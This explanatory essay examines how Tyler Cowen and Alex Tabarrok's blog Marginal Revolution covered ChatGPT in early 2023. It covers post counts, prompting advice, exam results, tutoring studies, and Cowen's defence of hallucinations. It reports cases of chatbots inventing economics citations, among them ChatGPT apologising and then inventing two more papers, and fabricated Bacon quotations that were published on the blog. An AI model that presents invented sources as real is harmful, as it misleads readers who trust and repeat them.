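# ChatGPT on the blog Marginal Revolution, January to February 2023

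## What was Marginal Revolution, and how much did it write about AI in early 2023?

Marginal Revolution is an economics blog that Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok, both professors at George Mason University in Virginia, have written since August 2003. In their own description, which another blog, mesazona (2023), reprinted in January 2023, they mention new posts every day and say that the site is both more and less than an economics blog because it also represents "the quirks of its authors". These quirks, which include Cowen's firm opinions about Singaporean food, take up much of the blog. Cowen also directs the Mercatus Center, a research institute at the university, writes a column for Bloomberg and hosts the interview podcast *Conversations with Tyler*. Tabarrok writes about drug regulation, patents and ways to fund public goods. Together they wrote the textbook *Modern Principles of Economics*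 and run Marginal Revolution University, which offers free online economics courses.

Most posts are short. A typical one is the abstract of a new working paper with a sentence of comment, a few paragraphs from Cowen's latest Bloomberg column, or a request for questions to put to a podcast guest. A numbered list called "assorted links", with a few words on each item, also appears nearly every day. In the nine days from 8 to 16 February 2023, the two put up 42 posts, between four and five a day, ranging in length from a tweet under a headline to many paragraphs.

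Readers appear on the blog mainly by sending in papers, arguing in the comments and sometimes writing most of a post by email. In January 2022 one of them, Lifan Zeng, wanted an Android app for the blog and built it. A year later, Cowen mentioned on Marginal Revolution (2023) that he relied on readers to catch his mistakes. The *Financial Times* profiled him that same month, so the audience went well beyond academic economists.

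### ChatGPT, and what Cowen already thought

The San Francisco company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. When Cowen and Tabarrok were posting about it in early January, it had been public for at most about five weeks.

ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. During training, the program receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every "token", which may be only a piece of a word). An algorithm then compares the prediction with the actual next word and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to make that word slightly more probable. After enough training, the program predicts "demand" after "supply and" with near certainty. "The main cause of the Industrial Revolution was" has many plausible continuations, so the program picks one,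 adds it to the text and predicts again. It repeats this process a few hundred times to write a 300-word answer.

A program with only this training might well respond to a question with five more questions, since that is how lists of questions go. So OpenAI paid people to write good answers and to rank the program's attempts, and used both to train it further. Nothing in the procedure requires the program to look up a fact. The question or instruction that a user types, called a prompt, is just the start of the text that the program continues, and sometimes the likely continuation is false. The usual name for a false statement, quotation or reference that comes out this way, as if it were true, is a hallucination. (Cowen mostly called the tool "Chat" or "GPT".)

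In *Average Is Over* (2013), Cowen had already argued that the labor market was splitting according to whether people's skills complement intelligent machines or compete with them. He expected those who work well with machines to prosper while many others saw their wages stagnate. His favorite example was freestyle chess, in which players may use any computer help they like. Some of the best freestyle players were unremarkable at ordinary chess but very good at knowing when to trust which program. On this view, working with a machine is a separate skill, only loosely related to expertise in the subject.

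In July 2020, Cowen wrote about GPT-3, an ancestor of the model behind ChatGPT, on the blog and in a Bloomberg column. OpenAI was then letting the first outsiders try GPT-3, and most people had never heard of it. In the column, Cowen suggested that it could rival the pandemic and the presidential election as the biggest news of the year.

The older argument, from *Average Is Over*, is easy to recognize in the blog's 2023 posts, often in just a few words. In mid-January Marginal Revolution linked to a two-minute Batman film made with AI, and the whole comment was "Skill of the operator people, skill of the operator." A day earlier it linked to a prediction that ChatGPT would make competent human secretaries more important than ever, with the comment that good operators would take on more projects than before.

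In 2005 Cowen wrote an article on novels as models, using "model" in the economist's sense of a simplified account of how one thing leads to another. When a reader who was thinking about LLMs reminded him of it, Cowen replied on Marginal Revolution that he had long believed text contains more such models than most people realize. LLMs, he wrote, had established this "far more definitively than I ever would have expected." If ordinary prose contains that much structure, a program that only learns to continue prose could pick up a good deal of economics.

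In February, Cowen also posted an excerpt from his remarks at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, in which he named ChatGPT, mRNA vaccines and green energy as signs that the "Great Stagnation" was probably ending. This was his term for the slowdown in rich countries' productivity growth after about 1973, which he had long argued happened mostly because the easy gains from combining fossil fuels with powerful machines had run out. He reasoned that new technology now has to clear a higher hurdle, because those gains are gone and there is more regulation, so an advance that clears it deserves more optimism than an earlier one would have. The argument assumes that ChatGPT had already cleared the hurdle, and in February 2023 there was no sign of that in productivity statistics.

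He already had a theory that allowed for this kind of machine, so his enthusiasm in January 2023 was not a change of mind. The theory may also have influenced his reports of how well the machine worked.

### The count

Six of January's ten archive pages and four from February hold 137 posts, and AI is the main subject of 21 of them, or 15%. The 21 exclude posts where AI is not the main subject, such as a podcast post with a question or two on AI and a post on a paper that uses machine learning to sort 57,863 early modern English texts by topic. The 28 links posts are never mainly about one thing, so they have their own column below. That column covers only 25 of them because the archive shows the other three as titles with no items underneath. The archive pages carry no dates, but the weekdays in the links posts' titles ("Friday assorted links") place each page to within a day or so.

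| Period in 2023 | Posts | Mainly about AI | Links posts with an AI item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of January | 8 | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| 5–8 January | 15 | 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 9–11 January | 14 | 2 | 3 of 3 |
| 15–18 January | 15 | 3 | 2 of 4 |
| 18–21 January | 15 | 2 | 0 of 2 |
| 28–31 January | 13 | 2 | 3 of 3 |
| 8–10 February | 14 | 3 | 2 of 2 |
| 11–13 February | 15 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| 14–16 February | 13 | 5 | 3 of 3 |
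| Late February | 15 | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| **Total** | **137** | **21** | **20 of 25** |

The share of posts about AI varied a lot. It rose from zero to five of thirteen posts within a few days in mid-February, partly because Microsoft's new Bing chatbot was in the news. Excluding the start of January, 18–21 January and 11–13 February raises the overall figure from 15% to 19%. A different sample of days would give a somewhat different figure, and subjective judgments about what a post is "mainly about" add a little more uncertainty.

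A count of posts also gives a tweet the same weight as an essay. The one AI post on the late-February page of Marginal Revolution is a tweet from a researcher at Meta, Facebook's parent company, announcing LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. An early January post presents Nathan Labenz's reasons to expect AI to keep getting cheaper. OpenAI had cut the price of its main models by two thirds in 2022, and the price of embeddings (strings of numbers that represent a text's meaning, useful for search) by 99.8%. Cowen added that he had no personal views on the specifics. A mid-February post, with the comment "Told you people that this was coming," shared an experiment by David Rozado, who had retrained an OpenAI model to give right-wing answers, the reverse of the leanings he had found in ChatGPT, for under $300 in computing costs.

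Much of the AI coverage in these weeks likewise briefly relayed other people's work. Only about five of the 21 posts concern whether AI systems might behave badly or dangerously. The rest are about using them, or about products, prices and side effects.

The count of posts mainly about AI leaves out the AI items in Marginal Revolution's links posts. Of the 25 links posts whose items survive, 20 had at least one item on AI, including all nine from February. On 11–13 February, no post was mainly about AI, but the blog linked to a paper on LLMs that teach themselves to use tools, a chess match between ChatGPT and the program Stockfish, and an essay by someone who had chosen OpenAI over academia.

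It also misses AI vocabulary in posts on other subjects. In January Marginal Revolution described abandoned books as "somewhere between GPT 3.3 and 3.8" in quality. It described Twitter threads about an attack on Iran as full of "hallucinations". In February it asked readers for theories about the objects that American jets were shooting down, and added "notice the prompt". At the end of January it ran a list of signs of "encroaching mental GPT-dom", presumably as a joke about Cowen himself. The signs included phrasing Google searches like prompts and telling a mistaken friend that they are hallucinating.

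### Did AI crowd out the rest?

On 14–16 February, the three days with the most AI coverage, Marginal Revolution had five posts on AI and five on other subjects, not counting links. Two of the others were about taxing land. Cowen worried that the homeowners who now block building in places like Palo Alto would also write the rules of a land tax and vote themselves the proceeds. A third was about a report on why rail construction in New York costs 20 times as much per kilometer as in Seoul. Part of the reason is too many supervisors. An extension of Boston's Green Line had 1.8 laborers per supervisor, while 2.5 or 3 is normal in New England. The fourth reported that paying Finnish mothers to stay home lowered their employment and their children's test scores. The last reviewed a Singaporean restaurant in a Virginia shopping mall, praising the laksa but finding the music too loud.

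Other weeks were similar. Around New Year, Marginal Revolution published a long argument that lead exposure was not the main driver of violent crime, and one of Cowen's regular lists of what he had been reading. Posts in the following weeks covered Britain's health service, Masaaki Suzuki's Bach recordings, the closing of the Copenhagen restaurant Noma and a biography of the philosopher Jacob Taubes. In early February, the blog covered Burt Bacharach, Chinese balloons and the economics of tipping.

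That shows the blog still covered its old subjects, but not whether they kept their share of posts. To check that, we need to compare with a month from before ChatGPT. Six archive pages of Marginal Revolution (2022) from January 2022 hold 81 posts, none mainly about AI. The closest is a link about software that identifies people by their style of chess.

Cowen and Tabarrok were posting at about the same rate then (27 posts in the six days from 3 to 8 January), so the AI posts of 2023 did not simply come on top. Something made way for them, and the likeliest candidates are easy to find:

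- Covid was the main subject of about 11 of the 81 posts in January 2022, with university lockdowns, school closures and vaccine delays among the topics. In early 2023 it had between five and seven of 137, depending on how one treats studies of the pandemic's economic aftermath.
- Crypto went from four posts to two, out of a larger total.
- Eight of the posts from January 2022 were Cowen's answers to readers' requests, on subjects from geology to why meetings are bad. The pages from 2023 have nothing like that batch.

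Covid, crypto and reader requests together fell from about 28% of posts to 7% at most, a bigger drop than AI's 15% can account for. All three could have fallen without ChatGPT. The omicron wave of Covid peaked in January 2022 and was long over a year later, the collapse of the exchange FTX in November 2022 had ended much of the excitement about crypto, and the number of reader requests varies anyway. So I don't think AI crowded these topics out. It mostly filled space left by other news, while posts on working papers, cities, restaurants and books continued. The comparison rests on one unusual month, though. A count for a month like September 2022 would be a fairer test, because Covid had already faded by then and ChatGPT had not yet arrived.

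Marginal Revolution was still covering AI in October 2023, when it carried a reader's view of President Biden's executive order on AI and a prediction of AI-driven religions. That month it also ran posts on corporate taxes and Claudia Goldin's Nobel Prize, which was its usual mix of subjects. These examples don't give a percentage to compare with the 15%.

One of the eight reader requests from January 2022 asked how a layperson should learn how an electric car works. On Marginal Revolution, Cowen advised watching some YouTube videos, reading a book or two, finding an expert who would answer questions, and then trying to explain it to somebody else. A year later he was putting such questions to ChatGPT. He compared this to posting a question on the blog and getting many comments back at once, without having to "clog up MR" with dozens of queries a day. He also expected GPT to draw some readers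 away from his own work. If he was right about his own habits, ChatGPT was displacing blog posts, but a count of the archive would miss this because the questions were never posted.

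## What did Cowen and Tabarrok think ChatGPT was good for?

Around 5 January 2023, Cowen wrote on Marginal Revolution that he already used ChatGPT regularly for research and learning. He had been asking it about Jonathan Swift, Adam Smith and the Bible, and it did very well on all three. He rated it far above Google and Wikipedia on obscure Swift pamphlets. It was weaker on current economists and public intellectuals. If he asked whether two living people had worked together, it made up a joint project "maybe fifty percent of the time". Cowen titled the post "ChatGPT and the revenge of history", because these strengths and weaknesses favor people who study old books.

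The fifty percent figure and the praise are both impressions, but Cowen could judge answers about Swift better than most users because he was reading Swift on church and state that month. He then generalized from his own experience to everyone else's: "Woe be unto those who cannot or do not use it effectively!"

Cowen also used ChatGPT for idle questions. On Jordan Schneider's podcast *ChinaTalk* (2023), he said a friend had wondered why the Ontario teachers' pension system is so large, and he asked ChatGPT because it was easier than Google. Somebody else wondered whether people knew during Tchaikovsky's lifetime that he was gay, and ChatGPT's answer was no. Cowen told Schneider that even if that answer was wrong, it showed something about the text ChatGPT was trained on.

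Cowen saw this difference himself. A few days later, in a post defending hallucinations, he asked readers to remember his "very special position" and warned that his view might not apply to them. A research assistant checks the facts in his books and several people look over his Bloomberg columns, so a tool that is often interesting and sometimes wrong suits him.

### What he expected for writers

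Around 7 January, Cowen considered what GPT would do to his own career. He expected to lose readers because they would be busy playing with it, even if it never learned to copy him. "I already would prefer to 'read GPT' than to read most of you," he told his readers. So he planned to put more effort into talks, meeting people face to face and "charisma". He thought established writers could keep going until a new generation replaced their audience, but that a twenty-year-old would have to plan very differently.

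In the same post, Cowen made the much broader prediction that people who learn to use GPT would be "significantly more productive" and would lead small teams that make the next big thing in learning and media, while most current contributors would miss out. His only evidence was a comparison with the early internet, and he admitted that nobody knew how big the next big thing would be.

He also told Schneider that classic texts would probably "re-emerge in value", because writers such as Plato, Kant and Adam Smith offer a big-picture vision that AI could not supply for some time, if ever. Moments later he called a return to those texts "My hope — not really a prediction". His nightmare was people asking an AI for a summary of Plato's *Republic*. The excerpt on Marginal Revolution stops just before these last two remarks, so Cowen sounds more confident there than in the full conversation.

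### How to ask a question

By early February, Cowen was often meeting people who thought ChatGPT was a passing fad, full of mistakes and banalities. He answered them in a Bloomberg column dated 6 February, *How Should You Talk to ChatGPT?* (Cowen, 2023), with a short guide to asking it questions. He posted part of the column on the blog a few days later.

Cowen's first example is "What is Marxism?", which gets a passable answer, probably no better than Wikipedia's. He suggested asking instead about the important developments in French Marxism in the second half of the 19th century. A good answer would mention Jules Guesde and Paul Lafargue, Marx's son-in-law, who led the French Workers' Party. Cowen's advice on Marginal Revolution was to "Keep on going", and the user can then ask what these people did and how they differed from their German counterparts, who already had a mass party.

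The other trick is to ask for an answer based on a particular thinker's ideas. He wrote that "What are the costs of inflation?" gets an unimpressive answer, so he suggested adding "Please answer using the ideas of Milton Friedman" or, better still, asking for a comparison of two economists.

Cowen explained that Friedman's name points ChatGPT to "a more intelligent corner of the ideas universe". ChatGPT works by predicting the next word, so it will most likely answer a bare question about inflation with the list found on countless web pages: money buys less, savers lose, shops reprint their prices. Friedman's name makes words from writing by and about him more probable. The answer may then turn to the money supply, or to the argument in his Nobel lecture that high inflation also tends to be erratic, which makes prices a worse guide for buyers and sellers. Asking ChatGPT to compare two economists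 helps for a similar reason, because a sentence that is true of both doesn't answer the question.

Follow-up questions work because ChatGPT continues the whole conversation, up to a length limit, so names and dates from the first answer narrow down the second. Mistakes carry over too, so if ChatGPT invents a French Marxist in its first answer, it may well compare him with Karl Kautsky in the next.

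Cowen's advice also works best for people who, like him, already know a lot. People who type "What is Marxism?" often don't know that France had its own Marxists, let alone which decades to ask about. The more obscure the question, the harder it is for a beginner to notice an invented answer.

In March, Cowen and Tabarrok expanded the advice into a paper on learning and teaching economics with LLMs. They recommended adding detail and specific keywords to a question and making it sound smart. Tabarrok introduced the paper in Marginal Revolution's *Teaching and Learning Economics with the AIs* (2023), where he argued against treating these programs as a chatty front end to the internet. ChatGPT could not search the web at the time, and its training text is not stored in a database. It can also respond to questions nobody has asked before. When the two asked how Fred Flintstone is like Hamlet,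 ChatGPT suggested that both struggle with their sense of purpose. "Not a bad answer for a silly question," Tabarrok wrote, and as far as they could tell it appeared nowhere online.

### Exams

Tabarrok wrote less about chatbots than Cowen did in these two months, but he supplied the blog's best-known evidence. Around 18 January he reported that Claude, a chatbot from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, had earned "a marginal pass" on a recent law and economics exam at George Mason. Business Insider and The Independent (*ChatGPT rival passes university exam*) both covered the result and attributed it to him. The grader did not know that a machine had written the paper, which rules out bias for or against AI, but this was only one exam, and Tabarrok gave no score.

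Tabarrok printed Claude's best answer, on how to reform intellectual property law, in Marginal Revolution's *AI Claude Passes Law and Economics Exam* (2023). Claude proposed cutting patent terms to 14 years and copyright terms to 28, limiting software patents and expanding fair use. Tabarrok objected that the answer was "mostly opinion with just a touch of support" and wanted more economic reasoning, but he still thought it was better than many human responses.

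He could have been harsher, because Claude also proposed lengthening the period between the end of copyright and a work's entry into the public domain. There is no such period, since a work enters the public domain when its copyright ends. The proposal also contradicts Claude's first one, to make works available sooner. This was the best of the answers, and a reader in a hurry can miss a mistake like this when the writing is fluent.

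Less than a week later, Cowen wrote in his Bloomberg column that the model had passed "with nice, clear answers". He no longer mentioned the marginal pass or the complaint about opinion.

The column also mentioned that ChatGPT had done worse on an undergraduate labor economics midterm given to it by Bryan Caplan, another George Mason economist. It scored 31 out of 100, a D. In *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*, on his blog Bet On It, Caplan took this as evidence against Tabarrok's view, as he understood it, that the AI was already as good at economics as most of their students. The result also strengthened his suspicion that enthusiasts pick out the best output. Caplan did not grade blind, and he acknowledged that readers might think him biased. But a D is not far from a marginal pass, and both results are consistent with a chatbot that wrote like a weak student who had done some of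 the reading.

On 29 January, Marginal Revolution linked to "GPT trained on MRU takes an MRU exam", another test, which could have shown whether course material helps GPT. MRU is Marginal Revolution University. The blog added no score or comment, so the link mostly shows that Cowen and Tabarrok were interested.

### Small jobs for economists

In February, Marginal Revolution recommended a "very good" new paper by Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, who made a stronger case for ChatGPT. *Language Models and Cognitive Automation for Economic Research* (Korinek, 2023) described 25 uses in six areas: generating ideas, writing, background research, data analysis, coding and mathematical derivations. Korinek rated each use on a scale from experimental to highly useful, and mostly used a close relative of ChatGPT.

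Korinek's main argument is that a program can save time even if it makes some mistakes, provided that checking the result is quicker than producing it. He would never hire a human assistant who regularly made basic logical errors with great confidence, but he found a program that does this useful because it responds at once. Handing a five-minute job to a person takes longer than doing it. Cowen made the same point about computer code in his January column, where he said that correcting a draft full of errors is often easier than starting from nothing.

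Korinek also published weak output. When he asked for ways in which AI might increase inequality, six of the ten answers began with "Increased use of AI-driven algorithms to". He warned that changing only the spacing or punctuation of a prompt can completely change the result, so one impressive answer in the voice of Milton Friedman is weak evidence that naming Friedman improved it.

He says LLMs increasingly have the advantage in producing text, while people have the advantage in judging it. This gives Cowen's enthusiasm a firmer basis, but only for users who can tell a good answer from a bad one, which students often can't do yet.

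### Would AI improve faster than people expected?

In *AI is improving faster than most humans realize*, Cowen (2023) based his argument on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. After about four hours of training, it was the best chess player ever, human or machine. Cowen granted that LLMs could not match that pace but expected them to improve in leaps, unlike cars, which get a little better every year.

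Chess is a special case, though, because every finished game has a result that lets the program score its own play without human help. An essay on inflation has no such result. Cowen partly answered this with the excerpt he posted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Is Improving Faster Than Most Humans Realize* (2023), according to which LLMs could already, or would soon, accurately evaluate each other's work, and this would speed up progress. Developers later relied heavily on automatic scoring, above all in mathematics and programming, where software can check the result.

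He also wrote that he had no prediction for the rate of improvement, which makes the forecast hard to disprove. Some details were easier to check. He thought GPT-4 might arrive in the first half of 2023, and OpenAI released it in March. He expected chatbots to gain web search "soon enough", and two weeks later Microsoft announced a chatbot that had it.

Caplan's doubts were a better test because he had put a date on them. After ChatGPT got a D on his midterm, he bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett that no AI would get As on five of six of his exams by January 2029. Three months later, a reader gave GPT-4 the same midterm. Caplan reported in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, on Bet On It, that it scored 73, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. He first suspected that his own blog post had ended up in the training data, but knowledgeable friends assured him that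 it hadn't. Barnett wrote in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that he had been surprised Caplan was so unmoved by the D, since ten years earlier a program usually couldn't write a coherent exam answer.

One midterm doesn't settle a bet about six exams, but it shows that an economist with every reason to follow the subject badly misjudged how fast AI would improve, as Cowen had said people would. By 2026, an undergraduate midterm was no longer a useful test of the best models.

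### Did chatbots help people learn?

The column also recommended LLMs as tutors and predicted that much better ones would come soon. With Schneider, Cowen was more careful. He expected children who took the initiative with an AI tutor to become "much smarter, more quickly", while life for the rest would be more like it was before the internet. He could also imagine AI working like an iPad that keeps people busy and makes them slightly stupider.

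In early 2023 there was little evidence to test this against. Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani, Alp Sungu and colleagues have since run the most useful experiment, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). They randomly assigned classes, with nearly a thousand students in total, at a Turkish high school to practice mathematics with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, a version that gave hints written with teachers' help, or only their books and notes. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hint version by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used only books and notes, while the hint group scored about the same as the books group.

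Greg Kestin, Kelly Miller, Anna Klales and colleagues (2025) reported a much more positive result in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*. Nearly 200 Harvard physics students took one lesson in class and another at home with an AI tutor. They learned more than twice as much with the tutor, typically in less time. However, the instructors had written worked solutions into the tutor and made it go one step at a time. The students were also tested right after the lessons, so the study didn't measure how much they remembered a month later.

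Cowen doubted that text-only AI would be a game changer in poorer countries, at least at first, because it demands more literacy than YouTube. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, Martín De Simone, Federico Tiberti, Maria Barron Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) tested a similar claim in Nigeria. Secondary school students who attended six weeks of after-school sessions with a chatbot gained about 0.3 standard deviations over students who didn't attend, a large effect for such a short program. But teachers guided the sessions, and the comparison group got no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the teachers and the added hours.

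Adults can also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, and those without one averaged 67%. Within the AI group, people who asked the assistant to explain concepts did better than people who let it write the code. These subgroups were small, and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been keener to learn.

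That last pattern fits Cowen's two groups, and his habit of asking repeated follow-up questions is close to what the better learners did. The Turkish result fits less well. Cowen thought the difference would come from the learner's initiative, but in Turkey the chatbots were assigned to classes at random, so the gap in exam scores between the two came from the software. The ChatGPT he was recommending in January 2023 was much more like the plain version.

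Cowen told readers of his column that he would teach his students that semester how to write a paper using LLMs. Three years later, in an interview published by the Hoover Institution (2026), he argued that college classes should devote significant time to learning how to use AI. The experiments give him some support, since how people use a chatbot seems to matter a great deal, but none tested whether a course in using one changes how much students learn.

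## What did Cowen say about ChatGPT's errors, and how did that hold up?

Cowen's habit of asking ChatGPT question after question suits only someone who can tolerate a fair number of wrong answers. He went further around 9 January 2023, writing in the Marginal Revolution post *What is an optimum degree of LLM hallucination?* that he did not want an LLM with fewer hallucinations.

Cowen's ideal tool would let users set the amount of hallucination in advance. He would choose zero for checking facts and something higher for poetry, life advice or inspiration. He argued that nobody insists on friends with zero hallucination, and that people read fiction. This is ordinary economic reasoning, in which the best error rate depends on the harms and benefits of errors for each task and needn't be zero.

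ChatGPT had no such dial. Developers who used OpenAI's models directly did have a somewhat similar setting called temperature, which changes how often the program picks a less probable next word. If two words have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 69% and 31%, and at zero the program always picks the first. But if the first word is false, a low temperature only makes the program give the same false answer more consistently.

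So Cowen had to defend the hallucinations he was actually getting. He found them interesting in themselves, because they show what the world would look like if it matched the statistical patterns in text. For example, ChatGPT invented joint projects for living economists. Going by the text alone, two people who write about the same things for the same readers seem likely to have worked together. Cowen also got ideas from the hallucinations. He granted that many were simple factual errors, but said many others contained "alternative models of the world" and suggested what to ask next.

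Cowen meant his comparison of ChatGPT with blog comments as praise. He wrote that many comments are hallucinations too, but that he learns from them collectively and follows up the good ones himself. Using ChatGPT had raised his opinion of his own blog's comment section. One weakness in the comparison is that commenters are different people who correct each other, while ChatGPT's answers all come from one program, and there is no particular reason for its mistakes to cancel out.

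Cowen ended by saying that no model fits the real world perfectly and that "Models too are hallucinations." That comparison is harder to accept, because an economist who assumes away transport costs says so and readers can allow for it, but readers get no such warning about an invented fact.

Cowen gave the caveat that assistants, editors and readers check his work, and he also had twenty years of practice at looking things up. He used the caveat to argue that somebody already "awash in fact-checking" gains more from another idea than from another verified fact. He also thought that critics exaggerated ChatGPT's unreliability, and pointed out that users can ask it for references.

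### Papers that did not exist

Less than two weeks later, the economist Joy Buchanan and the graduate student Will Hickman (2023), in *ChatGPT Cites Economics Papers That Do Not Exist*, showed what can happen when users do that. They asked ChatGPT how experimental economists measure attitudes to risk. The answer read well, but only one of the references they discussed seemed relevant. Another was a real paper on a different subject. A third had almost the same title as a famous article by Vernon Smith but named Charles Plott as the author.

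ChatGPT answered a question on perishable assets and price bubbles by citing two papers, neither of which existed. When Buchanan and Hickman told it this, it replied with an apology, a promise to use only existing papers, and two more papers that did not exist. On behavioral economics in general, it correctly cited "Prospect Theory" and *Nudge*, two of the best-known works in the field.

They mentioned Cowen's word "hallucinations" and conceded that such errors might be whimsical in a more artistic pursuit. Cowen would presumably have agreed, since he wanted the dial set to zero for facts, but his readers had only one setting available.

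Buchanan, Hill and Shapoval (2024) measured the problem these anecdotes described in *ChatGPT Hallucinates Non-existent Citations*. They wrote three prompts for each category in the *Journal of Economic Literature* classification, the standard subject list for economics. Buchanan described the prompts in Economist Writing Every Day's *New Paper with Evidence that ChatGPT Hallucinates Nonexistent Citations* (2023). The broadest asked for a summary of work in the category, with citations from published papers. The next named a well-known topic, such as technological change in developing countries. The narrowest asked for an explanation of something specific, such as how electric vehicles were affecting the car industry.

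More than 30% of the citations from GPT-3.5, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, did not exist. Buchanan reports in *GPT-4 Generates Fake Citations* that when researchers ran the same prompts through GPT-4 several months later, over 20% of its citations were still fake. On the narrowest prompts, only 57% of GPT-4's citations were real.

The wording changed along with the topic (the narrowest prompts said "explain" instead of "summarize"), so specificity may not account for the whole drop. The headline figures also count only references that don't exist, so they leave out real papers on the wrong subject, like the one in the risk example.

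Still, the pattern complicates Cowen's advice, in his guide to prompting, to replace vague questions with specific ones. Specific questions probably do produce more interesting answers, but they also take users to the topics where ChatGPT invents the most.

### Francis Bacon and the printing press

In late February, Cowen published a post that named Francis Bacon, the English philosopher and statesman, as the printing press's most important 17th-century critic. The post listed four objections that Bacon supposedly had to printing. It included long quotations that Bacon never wrote, attributed to numbered chapters and sections of *The Advancement of Learning* (1605).

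Several of the blog's commenters spotted the problem and suspected a chatbot. The technology writer Mathew Ingram had already recommended the post in his newsletter. A day later, on 1 March, Ingram (2023) told his readers in *A note about Francis Bacon, and the ChatGPT engine* that he could find one of the quotations only on Cowen's blog. The quotation, about three inventions, included the words "the please say more second has made them more vain and arrogant".

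Ingram took "please say more" in the Bacon quotation for an instruction to ChatGPT. If he was right, ChatGPT's answer probably stopped mid-sentence, the user asked it to continue, and somebody later copied the whole exchange without noticing the request. It is hard to think of another way the words could have got there.

The rest of the evidence is weaker but supports the same conclusion. Cowen was using ChatGPT for this kind of question all the time. When Maria Bustillos asked ChatGPT about Bacon for *The Nation*, in *Just Because ChatBots Can't Think Doesn't Mean They Can't Lie* (2023), it promptly produced more fake quotations and chapter titles. The false passage also resembles what a program would write by continuing familiar text. Bacon did discuss printing, gunpowder and the magnet together in *Novum Organum* (1620), where he said they had "changed the whole face and state of things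 throughout the world". The false passage places the three inventions in *The Advancement of Learning* instead and adds a complaint. In the real *Advancement of Learning*, Bacon counts printing among the advantages of his age because it brings books to people of every fortune. The fake quotation doesn't suit the post very well either, since the order in which the post lists the inventions implies that the compass is the one that made people vain.

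None of this proves that the text came from ChatGPT rather than another chatbot, and Cowen has apparently never said whether it did. He did not answer Bustillos's emailed questions. He then took the post down without explanation between 5 March, when a copy was saved in the Internet Archive, and 17 March, the date of her article. Two years later, in *OpenAI’s o3 and Tyler Cowen’s Misguided AGI Fantasy*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was still complaining that Cowen had deleted the post without public acknowledgement.

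A kinder theory is that Cowen fabricated the post deliberately, though even then a chatbot wrote the quotations. Ingram wondered whether the post was an elaborate satire on fears about AI. Bill Benzon, in New Savanna's *ChatGPT on printing, arithmetic, the clockwork universe, and the steam engine* (2023), had no doubt that Cowen made it up with ChatGPT's help and was waiting for the commenters to catch him. But people who set a test like that normally announce the result, and Cowen had every reason to do so once the commenters had passed, so the silent deletion looks much more like embarrassment.

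Meanwhile the errors spread. Bustillos found that a Google search for 17th-century criticism of the printing press led to Cowen's post. On 9 March, more than a week after Ingram's warning, Chuck Dinerstein of the American Council on Science and Health recommended the post and repeated the quotation about the three inventions. After a reader alerted him, Dinerstein (2023) admitted the mistake in *I Have Spread a Lie*, said that he would now take Cowen's thoughts with "a much larger grain of salt", and suggested that Cowen owed his readers a mea culpa. In the Wikimedia-l mailing-list thread *Bing-ChatGPT* (2023), one participant thought that Cowen still had the credentials to count as a reliable expert on Wikipedia, and another replied that this might not be true for much longer.

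The episode casts doubt on two of Cowen's January claims. He had found that ChatGPT rarely went wrong on Swift, Adam Smith and the Bible, and wondered whether this was because those texts are settled. *The Advancement of Learning* is about as settled as a text can be. His impression of Swift may still have been right, but a text's age doesn't seem to prevent errors. The amount written on the exact question and the form of the answer probably matter more. The form matters because a summary can still be accurate with a wrong word in it, while a quotation can't. Asking about the most important critic of the press also implies that there was one, and a program that continues text will tend to supply a name.

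Cowen later interviewed GPT-4 on his podcast as if it were Jonathan Swift. Buchanan wrote in *GPT showing off on Conversations with Tyler*, at Economist Writing Every Day, that the replies were nuanced and that she saw nothing suspicious in them. But like most listeners, she did not know enough Irish history to judge, as she admitted.

The other claim was that Cowen could tolerate hallucinations because other people check his work. For a blog post, the checking starts after publication. It worked in that his readers caught the error within days, but Ingram had recommended the post before he noticed anything wrong, and Dinerstein repeated the quotation even after the error was public. Deleting the post made things worse for anyone who had already believed it, because they could no longer find a correction there.

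Cowen's argument about the dial also has a gap. He asked how much hallucination was best for him as a reader of ChatGPT's answers. Once he publishes an answer, much of the harm from a mistake falls on other people, an externality his argument leaves out. Bustillos needed less than two minutes to find the real text of Bacon's book. It would have taken far less effort for Cowen to check once than for thousands of readers to check separately.

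### Berthold Lasker's chess

Cowen fared better in a later dispute. On 31 July 2025, he wrote on the blog that Berthold Lasker, brother of the world chess champion Emanuel Lasker, had developed in the 1880s what was later called "Fischer Random" chess, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. His only link for the claim was to an answer from o3, an OpenAI model.

David Barry, a critic named in *Spreading misinformation by trusting ChatGPT* (Boris, 2025), checked the answer and found that its sources were either missing or invented. He accused Cowen of spreading a hallucination. Barry also consulted GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, and got the advice to treat the claim as a rumor. Cowen replied on Twitter that volume three of the Lasker biography confirmed it all. "Good luck finding a copy of that book," he added, "but I have mine at home."

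Barry got a copy of the biography. On page 13 he read that shuffled chess had been popular at a Berlin café in the 1880s and that Berthold had championed it, though the idea was more than two hundred years old. In *Partial retraction of 'Misinformation on Marginal Revolution'*, published under his Substack name, pappubahry, he withdrew the charge that Cowen had been gullible. He noted that Cowen's date matched the book, while o3 had dated the idea to about 1890 to 1892. So Cowen had very likely read the biography and then linked to the chatbot instead.

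Barry still objected to the word "developed" and stood by his analysis of the o3 text, which he called "littered with errors and references that do not exist". He also thought, rightly, that the historians who had found the story in the archives deserved the credit. Cowen knew more than his link showed, but readers who clicked on it could not tell this case from the Bacon one.

### Was the bug fixed?

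In January 2023, Cowen wrote on Marginal Revolution about the invented collaborations, "Presumably that bug will be fixed." Buchanan also expected fake citations to end soon because they are easy to catch.

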